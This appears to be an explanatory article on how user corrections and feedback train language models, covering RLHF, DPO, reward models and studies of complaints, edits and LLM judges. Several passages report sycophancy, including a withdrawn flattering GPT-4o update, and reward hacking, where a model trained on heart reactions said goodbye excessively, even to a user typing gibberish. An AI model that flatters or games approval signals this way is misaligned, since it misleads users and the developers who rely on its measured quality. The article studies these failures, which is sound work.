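# Learning from user corrections, and the errors that users do not notice

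## How user feedback reaches a model

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT has billions of weights, the numbers that determine its answers. These weights change only when the developer trains a new version, not during a conversation. For that training, the developer can use the ratings people gave the old version, the complaints they typed and the questions they had to ask twice.

A *user correction* is feedback from a user that an answer was wrong, given through a message, an edit or another action. *Explicit feedback* is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs down or a choice between two answers. *Implicit feedback* is a judgement that the developer infers from the user's behaviour, such as rephrasing a question or deleting suggested code. Both kinds measure approval, meaning whether a person accepts an answer. Users can approve of an answer that is wrong,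 and they do not correct errors that they do not recognise.

Suppose the owner of an online shop in California asks a chat assistant for a short program that reads a file of orders and prints the average order value for each month. The program has two errors. It looks for a column named "amount", but the column is named "total", so the program stops with an error message. It also treats the order times as California time, but the shop's software records them in UTC, which is seven or eight hours ahead, so the program counts orders from the last evening of each month in the next month. The owner types "it crashes, the column is total". The assistant corrects the column name, the program prints plausible averages, and the owner writes "perfect, thanks" and closes the window.

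### How far a correction can reach

The complaint has already had one effect, since the second program runs. This required no training, because the complaint became part of the text the model used to produce its next answer. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a paper on learning from logged chats, points out that this kind of improvement disappears once the feedback is no longer in the text. If the owner opens a new chat tomorrow, the model may well guess "amount" again.

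A memory feature applies the correction to the same user's later conversations. The product stores a note ("orders file: column is total") and adds it to the model's input whenever that user returns. The model's weights don't change, and other users don't benefit.

Changing the weights of the shared model affects everybody who uses the next version, including people whose files do have a column named "amount", so the developer has to decide how widely the lesson applies. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* stresses that a single user message may imply several changes that hold under different conditions, or may give no reliable basis for a lasting change. Here, the column name is a fact about one file, and the lesson worth teaching everybody, which the file's owner never typed, is probably to check the column names before using them.

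In an intermediate case, the weights change for one person only. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested models small enough to run on a user's own device. Each had a small add-on set of weights, which the system retrained every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted.

### From reaction to training signal

User feedback goes through several steps before it can change a model's weights, and some information about the error is lost at each one. The user has to notice the error and react to it, the reaction has to be logged, and a person or a program has to turn the log entry into a label or a score.

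The owner noticed the crash because the computer displayed it, but no message appears when the evening orders are misplaced. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, on a customer-service benchmark, simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database in which the agent was supposed to do the work. A separate model classified the customers' reactions and selected the satisfied ones as training material. It classified them correctly, yet 80% of what it selected were failed tasks for which the customer had thanked the agent. A better classifier would not have helped, because the customers did not know the tasks had failed. The experiment used small models and simulated customers, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about commercial assistants, but the shop owner's "perfect, thanks" was also praise for work with an error the owner had not noticed.

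Users who notice an error often say nothing. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained a model on the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message; about 0.1% of messages receive one. Typed reactions are more common. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*, examined 223 conversations, filtered from the first 300 in a large public collection, and found feedback in 77. Of the 101 instances of feedback, 37 were repeated or rephrased requests and only 9 were praise. They also examined 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, in which annotators had marked 48 errors and users had given feedback 11 times.

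The log holds only part of what happened. According to *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, a log entry consists of the user's task with its context, the model's response, and the user's next message. If the owner had renamed the column by hand instead of complaining, the log would contain a program and no objection. It also will not show the accountant finding in March that the monthly figures disagree with the bank's. Developers deliberately leave out more material. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues took customers' prompts only from OpenAI's test interface, excluded production data, and kept at most 200 prompts per user (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Some products never train on users' choices. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers may use these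 choices only to compare models.

Converting users' messages into a feedback signal also introduces errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model search for feedback in conversations they had annotated by hand. It marked 134 passages as feedback, but only 58 were correct, and it missed 43 of the 101 real instances. They consider many of the false alarms debatable and expect stronger models to do better, which seems likely because they used a compressed version of a 2023 model. Politeness is a harder problem. The first version of Kongsilp's reaction reader classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with a confidence above 0.9.

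Even perfectly interpreted feedback leaves out a lot of detail. A thumbs down on the owner's first program does not identify the faulty line. The thanks for the second program apply to all of it, including the time-zone error.

### Policy, reward model and RLHF

A *policy* is the model treated as a probability distribution that gives each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The *base policy* is the model before the training step in question. Training makes good answers more probable, which requires a score for every answer, including those no user has seen. Recorded reactions cover only the answers users saw, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people will approve.

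The usual raw material is comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and trained the reward model so that the difference between two scores gives the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score, or reward, of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. This probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if $y$ scores one point higher, and 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Han and colleagues had only hearts, not comparisons, so their reward model estimates the probability that an answer will receive a heart. They trained it on a million examples and raised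 the share of answers with hearts to 10%, because otherwise almost none of the examples would have had one.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the policy. The policy generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. According to Lambert, RLHF is now one part of a longer process in which developers first train on example answers and also use reinforcement learning on tasks where an automatic check of the result determines the reward.

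A policy that pursued the reward without limit would drift towards whatever answers the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write it, for each prompt $x$, as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

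The first term is the expected reward: the average of $r(x,y)$ over answers drawn from the new policy $\pi$. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

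The penalty is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one gives more probability to answers that the base policy seldom gave. A smaller positive number $\beta$ makes the penalty stronger, so the policy barely changes when $\beta$ is small, and the reward dominates when $\beta$ is large.

This problem has an exact solution. Giving a little more probability to an answer $y$ changes the objective at the rate

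$$r(x,y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right)$$

At the best policy this rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise shifting probability from one answer to another would still raise the total. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

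where $\pi^{*}$ is the optimal policy and $Z(x)$ merely makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability of an answer is its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, rescaled. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising models' answers, goes through the derivation in full and shows that the solution is unique. It follows the other common convention, in which $\beta$ multiplies the penalty and the exponent contains $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ there means little change.

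Suppose the base policy answers the shop owner's request with a program that crashes (reward 0) in 60% of cases and one that runs (reward 1) in the other 40%. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09, so the share of crashing programs falls to 36%. With $\beta = 3$, it falls to 7%. An answer that has zero probability under the base policy stays at zero, whatever its reward. The formula has no term for correctness, so the time-zone error makes an answer less likely only if whoever supplied the judgements behind $r$ marked it down.

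Real training only approximates this ideal. The formula treats the answers to each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one prompt also changes its answers to others. One user's correction also competes with everything else in the training mix. In Meta's runs, the heart reward had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, which were scored by separate reward models. A model can also gradually lose what it learned from a correction. Kongsilp's nightly training, for example, repeats only the 150 most recent examples.

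### Testing and release

The new version still has to pass the developer's tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, lists the checks for a ChatGPT update. Staff run the model on fixed sets of test questions, experts try it by hand, and the company evaluates its safety separately. The company then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everybody else's.

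Meta's A/B test gave each version at least a million prompts. The version with the lower heart weight received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the version with the higher weight received 28% more, though scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Han and colleagues also checked their reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. The researchers argue that this justifies blocking releases that score worse, alongside checks of factuality and safety.

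A repair can be lost at this stage if the version that contains it fails an unrelated test. The larger weakness is that an A/B test measures approval, which training has already optimised for. If shop owners cannot see the time-zone error, it will not lower ratings in the test, just as it did not in the training data. A fixed test question with a known answer could catch the error if somebody wrote one about time zones.

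### Users and annotators

The people who rank answers for a reward model are often *annotators* paid by the developer, not users. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

The shop owner wrote the question and knows what the figures are for. An annotator has to guess, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess may differ from what the user meant. The owner knows that the shop is in California but perhaps cannot read the code. An annotator who programs could see that the code ignores time zones, without knowing whether that matters for this shop's file. The owner wants to get on with the accounts and will check only as much as that seems to require. Checking is the annotator's job, and the developer can say what to check for. In their final evaluations, Ouyang and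 colleagues told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Even so, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

Users and annotators also differ in what they gain from a pleasing answer. A user who has stated an opinion or shared a piece of writing may enjoy hearing that it is right or good, while an annotator reading the same exchange has less at stake. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Separating the two roles is meant to reduce *sycophancy*, which is agreement or flattery that sacrifices accuracy. But it makes long conversations impractical to judge, since the writer has to wait for someone else to choose an answer before continuing.

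Han and colleagues argue for the opposite course because annotators' judgements may not reflect what everyday users want. The objection is fair, but their own data show problems with switching to user feedback. Heart reactions clustered in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, often as a way of saying goodbye, and the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals. In the owner's program, an annotator is more likely to catch a flaw that is visible in the code, while the owner is more likely to catch a poor fit between the code and the business. Catching the time-zone error requires knowledge of both the code and the business.

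Learning from users' replies is older than today's chat assistants. Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, had a model learn by predicting how a teacher would reply to its answers, with promising results even without any reward. Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, extended the method to a model that updates as feedback comes in. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot that asked for corrections. It estimated from a person's messages whether they were satisfied, and if not, it replied "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" Adding 60,000 such corrections to 20,000 examples of human conversation raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 37.8% at picking the right reply out of 20. Training on its own replies, chosen because the estimated satisfaction was high, lowered accuracy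 to 22.7%. After InstructGPT, using hired annotators became the industry standard. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2023), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, combined the two approaches by paying crowdworkers both to hold the conversations and to judge them, and found that a further round of deployment and retraining brought further gains. Meta collected hearts from the public, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains directly on what the user writes next, without ratings.

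## What users' reactions say about an answer

A user who writes "It crashes, the column is total" gives a developer close to the best possible feedback, because the user has identified both the fault and the fix. Most reactions contain less information, and what they leave out depends on the kind of reaction.

### Ratings and side-by-side choices

A thumbs up or down is a deliberate judgment of the answer, but few users give one. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 programmers at Google who used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The programmers rated the answer in about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, or 0.16%.

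Users also choose whether to rate an answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude, cautions that users may be more likely to rate answers that were notably helpful or problematic. An ordinary-looking answer with a small mistake probably gets no rating.

Some products show users two answers and ask which is better. The comparison can reveal an error that the user would not have noticed in either answer alone. If one program converted the shop's order times and the other did not, the monthly averages would differ, and the owner might wonder why. If both programs skipped the conversion, the owner would choose between them for some other reason, such as the layout. Users can make these choices only when the developer offers them, so the number of choices depends mostly on the product. Hong and colleagues also doubt that these choices match ordinary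 behaviour, since people usually see one answer at a time.

### Edits, retries and silence

An edit shows exactly which words or lines the user changed, but not whether the change fixed an error or suited the user's taste. The text that the user left alone may also be wrong. For code completion, researchers often use a simpler measure, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. Nam and colleagues consider this measure useful for code completion but unsuitable for chat, where users do not necessarily accept any suggestion.

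A user who presses "regenerate" or sends the same request again wants another answer but gives no reason. The first answer may have been wrong, or the user may want a second poem. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 4.77% of the messages, the user repeated a request without adding anything. Hong and colleagues found 10,337 repeats in their 40,000 sessions, about 160 for every dislike.

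Leaving is the hardest reaction to interpret, because satisfied users leave too. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 334,319 that went beyond the first answer. The other two-thirds contain no written reaction. Leaving can be easier to interpret when the user has already complained. In a random sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues saw more than 83% of conversations end immediately after a poor reply to the complaint.

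Some users stop using the product. Google programmers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were less likely to use the assistant in the next, but the correlation was only 0.15. Developers also cannot tell from a user's departure which answer caused it.

Other actions are just as ambiguous. Hong and colleagues point out that a user may share an answer because they are satisfied with it or because they want to complain about it. They also treated a very quick next message as a sign that the user had only skimmed the answer, and found 756 such cases. A user who skims an answer is unlikely to notice a subtle error.

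### Follow-up messages

Users reveal much more in what they type next than in ratings. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect positive or negative sentiment in the programmers' follow-up messages. The model found sentiment in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as had a rating, and most of it was negative. Its labels matched human readers' labels in 75% of a sample. The model often mistook pasted error messages for complaints, so the researchers had to add a step that separated them from the programmers' own words.

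Jin and colleagues report a much higher figure for WildChat, where users tried again and gave some feedback in 26.51% of their messages and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%. After the fifth turn, the share with repeated attempts and feedback rose to 83.15%. Much of the difference from Google's 8% probably comes from the definitions. Jin and colleagues count a neutral request for more detail as feedback, but Nam and colleagues looked for sentiment, which such a request doesn't contain.

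Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) sorted feedback in conversation into five types. The examples here are messages the shop owner might have typed, and the counts come from the 101 instances the researchers found by hand.

| Type | What the user does | Example | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the same request again, perhaps in other words | "I wanted the average for each month" | 37 |
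| Make aware with correction | Points out an error and explains it or supplies the fix | "It crashes, the column is total" | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | Points out an error and adds nothing | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | "Do these averages include refunds?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | Confirms that the answer was good, or thanks the model | "Perfect, thanks" | 9 |

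Only 18 of the 101 messages explained an error or how to fix it. The researchers place requests for clarification between praise and complaint, because such a request suggests the answer was heading in the right direction. A rephrased request is easy to miss because on its own it looks like a new question.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues took these patterns from an earlier classification that also had a type for users who ignore an error and continue. They dropped that type because it makes sense only if somebody has separately marked the error. Dropping it is reasonable in a study of feedback, but it leaves no category for the time-zone error.

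Users also complain about things other than mistakes. Hong and colleagues used a language model to identify the main reason for dissatisfaction in 1,000 cases of negative feedback. The main reason was excessive length or repetition in 34.3% of cases, incomplete work in 24.8% and factual errors in 11%. Users may mind factual errors less than long-windedness, or they may notice the errors less often, and these counts don't show which explanation is right. Recognising a false statement takes knowledge that the user may not have had when asking, while anyone can see that an answer is too long.

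Outsiders have trouble predicting a user's reaction from the text of an exchange. Three people with customer-service experience each judged 50 exchanges and were right about the user's satisfaction in 66% to 74% of them. The best of 26 general-purpose language models was right 75.3% of the time, but it identified only 61.5% of the dissatisfied users. A developer who used such a model's guesses to fill in missing reactions would undercount dissatisfied users.

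### Training on complaints

Complaints are common enough to collect in large numbers, but it is less clear that they make good training material. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's users received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their logs, and mostly brought everyday tasks. The LMSYS conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and many users came to test them.

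The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Two of them labelled about half of the conversations separately, which allowed them to calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback at all. GPT-4o-mini, the small OpenAI model that labelled the messages for the larger analysis, was much less reliable. Only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found 36% of the ones the researchers had marked.

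Negative feedback was most frequent late in conversations, where more than half of user messages contained some kind of feedback. Refusals explain little of the negative feedback, since they made up less than 3% of answers whatever the user's reaction. Poorly specified requests may explain some of it in the LMSYS data, where prompts that led to complaints scored lower for quality than random prompts, but the WildChat data showed no such gap. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the model for complying with inappropriate requests. Training a model to repeat whatever users praised would reinforce this compliance.

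Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn negative feedback. In one condition they gave the model only the request, and in the other they also gave it the original answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers of each kind from each collection.

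MT-Bench consists of 80 short two-part questions written by people. In three of four comparisons on this test, models trained on answers informed by users' complaints scored higher than models trained on answers written without the complaints. The largest gain was from 5.77 to 6.32 points. On WildBench, whose questions come from real conversations and are more than five times as long on average, the models trained on complaint-informed answers scored lower in all four comparisons, in one case 31.8 compared with 51.7.

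Liu and colleagues offer two explanations but test neither. The complaints may help only with easier tasks. Alternatively, because WildBench requests tend to be explicit, a model that has learned to guess what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely. The second explanation fits the training method. The model learned to produce the improved answer from the original request alone, so if a complaint added a new wish, the model learned to supply something the request did not mention. Training on the shop owner's complaint in this way would teach the model to guess "total" before anyone had named the column.

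Jin and colleagues had more success with WildChat. They used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite unsatisfactory answers using the users' complaints, and then trained the same model on the rewrites. In a test on other WildChat conversations, a language model chose the trained model's answers over ChatGPT's original ones 52% of the time. The figure was 46.3% when the training rewrites were made without the complaints.

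This benefit depended heavily on a filter that discarded rewrites with low scores from a reward model. Training on complaints improved the result over the untrained model by more than 20 points with the filter, but by only 2.5 points without it.

### Planted errors and real complaints

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that earlier researchers underrated feedback because their automatic evaluations were biased against it. In their own experiments, Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train models but asked them to revise faulty answers with and without feedback, and compared how often the revision fixed the fault.

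The researchers planted the errors themselves so that they would know what each one was. They started with 500 difficult questions, on subjects such as programming, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then produced four corrupted versions of each answer. One reversed a cause and its effect, one omitted a crucial detail, one replaced a name or number with a wrong one, and one inverted a logical condition. In one example of an omission, a command for deleting inactive users from a database is missing the word that restricts it to inactive users, so it deletes every user. Human reviewers checked 64 of the corrupted answers and confirmed that 92.2% were wrong.

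For each error, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short complaint in the style of a casual user, explaining how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash (the large model) and Qwen3-8B (the small model) then revised the answers. When revising without feedback, the model received only the conversation and an instruction to improve the answer. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had solved the problem. The researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

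| Source of the complaint | Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted error | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversation | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversation | Small | 26% | 53% |

On planted errors, the small model improved from 49.2% to 80.8% according to the paper's tables, a gain of about 32 points, but the figures in the paper's text give a gain of 35 points. The large model gained less because it could already repair most errors when asked to try again.

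A model unsurprisingly does better after somebody tells it the fix, so weaker complaints were the more informative test. Complaints that identified the problem without solving it raised the share of repaired answers by about 6 to 17 percentage points, and those that only called the answer wrong raised it by about 3 to 10. The bare complaint did not always help. For reversed causes and effects, the large model repaired 79.6% of answers after being told that something was wrong and 84.8% without any feedback.

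### Why an LLM judge can miss the improvement

The second finding concerns the *LLM judge*, a language model that compares or grades answers in place of a person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the two revisions and asked which was better. They included the conversation up to the faulty answer, but not the complaint. They then looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not.

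In real conversations, the judge preferred the successful revision in 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. With planted errors, it preferred the successful revision in 54.6% of 205 cases for the large model and about 81% of 574 for the small one.

When the judge compared an original answer with a corrupted copy that differed in little besides the planted errors, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. Comparing two independent revisions is harder because they differ in many ways at once. The revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style and fewer of substance, and the judge seems to have favoured the more polished writing.

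A judge's accuracy also depends on whether it could have solved the problem itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare revisions by the small model. Gemini chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had repaired the same error both with and without feedback, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed the feedback. A developer who used such a judge to select corrections for training could reject some of the corrections the model most needs.

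The evidence from real conversations is much weaker than the evidence from planted errors. People labelled a sample to check the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had solved the problem, and agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. Many of the real cases in which only one revision was judged to have worked may therefore be misclassified.

The 34% figure needs particular caution. Across all the real cases, the judge preferred the large model's revision with feedback 32.5% of the time, so restricting the comparison to cases where that revision should have won made almost no difference. This could mean that the judge missed the improvement, but noisy case selection would produce the same pattern. The 54.6% on planted errors is better evidence of a failing judge, though the failure may not be general. In a smaller trial with a third model, GPT-OSS-20B,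 the judge chose the successful revision 95.2% of the time.

### How much the disagreement settles

The two studies also used different complaints. Before the experiment on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash decide which feedback would improve the answer for anybody who asked the same question. It accepted 47.9% of the feedback. A human annotator reviewed 165 of its decisions and agreed with 86.1% of them. The rejected feedback included personal preferences and facts about one user's situation, as when somebody asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The shop owner's column name would also be rejected.

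Liu and colleagues did not separate general from personal feedback in this way. If roughly half of the complaints they studied applied only to the person who made them, that would explain some of the poor WildBench results even if the judge was not at fault.

Judge bias does not fully explain those results, because GPT-4 graded both benchmarks and the models trained on complaints mostly gained on one while losing on the other. Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare answers informed by a user's complaint with fresh answers from the same model. When the reward model was not given the complaint, it preferred the informed answer in only 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. When it was given the complaint, the figures rose to 48% and 44%. Revealing the complaint therefore helped the informed answers considerably, but only brought them close to parity with the fresh ones.

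Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold in training too, but their experiments do not test this. The experiments do show that a correction can give a model information it would not have found by rechecking its answer, and the evidence for this is strongest for planted errors. To train on corrections, a developer must still work out whether the user was right and which corrections apply to other users.

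Both studies also start from feedback that somebody gave. Liu and colleagues selected conversations because a user had objected. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, the simulated user always knew about the planted error, because the same model created the error and wrote the complaint. The model also rated how hard each error would be for a general reader to spot, but it wrote a complaint whatever the rating. Jin and colleagues also used simulated users, who pointed to mistakes in 10,000 mathematics solutions. Human annotators had already marked where those mistakes were. Training on this feedback raised average accuracy across four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

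## How a correction becomes a weight update

A developer can turn a user's complaint into a weight update in several ways, and the choice affects which parts of an answer the model learns to avoid. Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues at ETH Zurich and MIT give an example in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. A user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the assistant replies "YES, water is wet." The user then complains, "I said YES or NO only."

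The user could instead have pressed thumbs down, which the developer could use as a low reward for the answer. If the user had deleted everything after the first word, the developer would have two versions to compare. Training can also use the text of the complaint without first converting it into a rating or a rewritten answer.

### Ratings as rewards

A model writes an answer as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

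$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_i \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_i$ is the token in position $i$ and $y_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the developer compares the reward $r$ for an answer with the average reward $b$ for other answers to the same prompt, and moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) \;=\; (r-b)\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

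$\nabla_\theta$ denotes the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. Every token has the same multiplier, $r-b$, so a thumbs down makes "YES" less likely along with the unwanted words after it. This partly evens out over many examples, because the plain answer "YES" gets a good reward, which makes the word more likely again.

Training on user reactions can also mislabel good answers, as it did when Han and colleagues trained Meta AI on heart reactions. They chose hearts partly because hearts predicted which users would come back. New users whose rate of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. The researchers labelled answers with a heart 1 and all other answers 0, so an excellent answer to someone who never uses emojis got the same label as a bad answer.

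The policy then wrote four answers to each prompt and was trained on the highest-scoring one. People often leave a heart when signing off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The share of answers containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the lower heart weight and to 2.8% with the higher one. In one conversation, the model kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

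This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Helpfulness fell by 4% with the lower heart weight and 16% with the higher one, according to a reward model that predicts annotators' choices. Hearts measure satisfaction and the helpfulness score predicts approval, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answers became more or less correct.

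### Edits as preference pairs

Suppose the user deletes the explanation and keeps "YES". The developer now has a better answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$ to the same prompt. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the first section's formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ under RLHF. Solving that formula for the reward gives

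$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \log Z(x)\right]$$

The term $\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. The probability that a person prefers $y^+$ then depends only on the two policies:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

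Training adjusts $\pi$ to make this probability high for the recorded pairs. Both answers in the example begin with "YES" after the same prompt, so the terms for that word cancel. The update makes stopping after "YES" more likely and a comma less likely. A correction locates the fault much better than a rating does, but it provides no check on what the user left unchanged. If the right answer had been NO and the user had not known it, the pair would have been the same.

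*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares preference pairs with two other uses of edits. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited version, or train it to reduce the amount of editing. The methods differ most when the user changes nothing. Imitation treats the unedited answer as an example to copy, and the second method gives it the best possible score because the amount of editing is zero. As a preference pair, it consists of the same answer twice, so the bracket in the formula is zero for any policy and the model learns nothing.

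The theory behind these methods assumes that, whatever answer a user receives, the user's edit has at least some probability $\gamma$ of producing the best answer. Misra and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a round of editing closes at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the gap between the model's distribution over answers and the ideal one. For the shop owner from the earlier sections, who cannot see the time-zone error and so never edits it out, $\gamma$ is zero and the result guarantees no improvement.

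Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference pairs with simulated users. One language model wrote summaries and emails, and another edited them to suit hidden style preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. They measured the amount of editing relative to the length of the draft. For summaries, this ratio was 0.95 before training. When the training edits addressed every preference, imitation reduced it to 0.54, but preference pairs raised it to 1.08. When the edits addressed only some of the preferences, preference pairs did better than imitation, with 0.83 against 0.93. Training on both together reduced the ratio to 0.21 with complete edits and 0.36 with partial ones. These figures measure only how well a draft matches a user's style preferences, so a summary could score well and still misreport the article.

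The writing tasks come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), where GPT-4 simulated the user. GPT-4 edited every draft, even those that already met its preferences, so the researchers had it first decide whether a draft was acceptable and edit only if it was not. This simulated user is designed never to overlook anything, so an unedited draft meets the simulation's standard, but people also leave drafts unedited for other reasons.

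In machine translation, *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) trained a model on pairs of machine translations and the versions that people had corrected. Before training, the model gave the corrected version a higher probability in 57.8% of English–German test pairs. Preference training raised this to as much as 68.3%, while imitation produced a clear improvement only on the training examples. Preferring corrected translations is probably a better sign of correctness than preferring bullet points, but it still depends on which errors the people correcting them noticed.

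### Meta's rewrites of unsatisfactory answers

Most users who complain do not supply a corrected version, so in the WildChat experiment from the previous section, Jin and colleagues at Meta had the model write one. Each rewrite that passed their filter formed a preference pair with the original answer.

To avoid training on the output of OpenAI's models, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama. A user's complaint could therefore be paired with an answer that the user had never seen, and that may not have had the fault they complained about.

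They also used requests that drew no feedback. A language model summarised each user's past conversations, for example noting that the user likes statistics. The policy then wrote 64 answers to each request, and a reward model that had the summary picked the best and the worst as a pair. This replaces the missing feedback with a prediction of what the user would have liked, which adds no new information about whether an answer is true.

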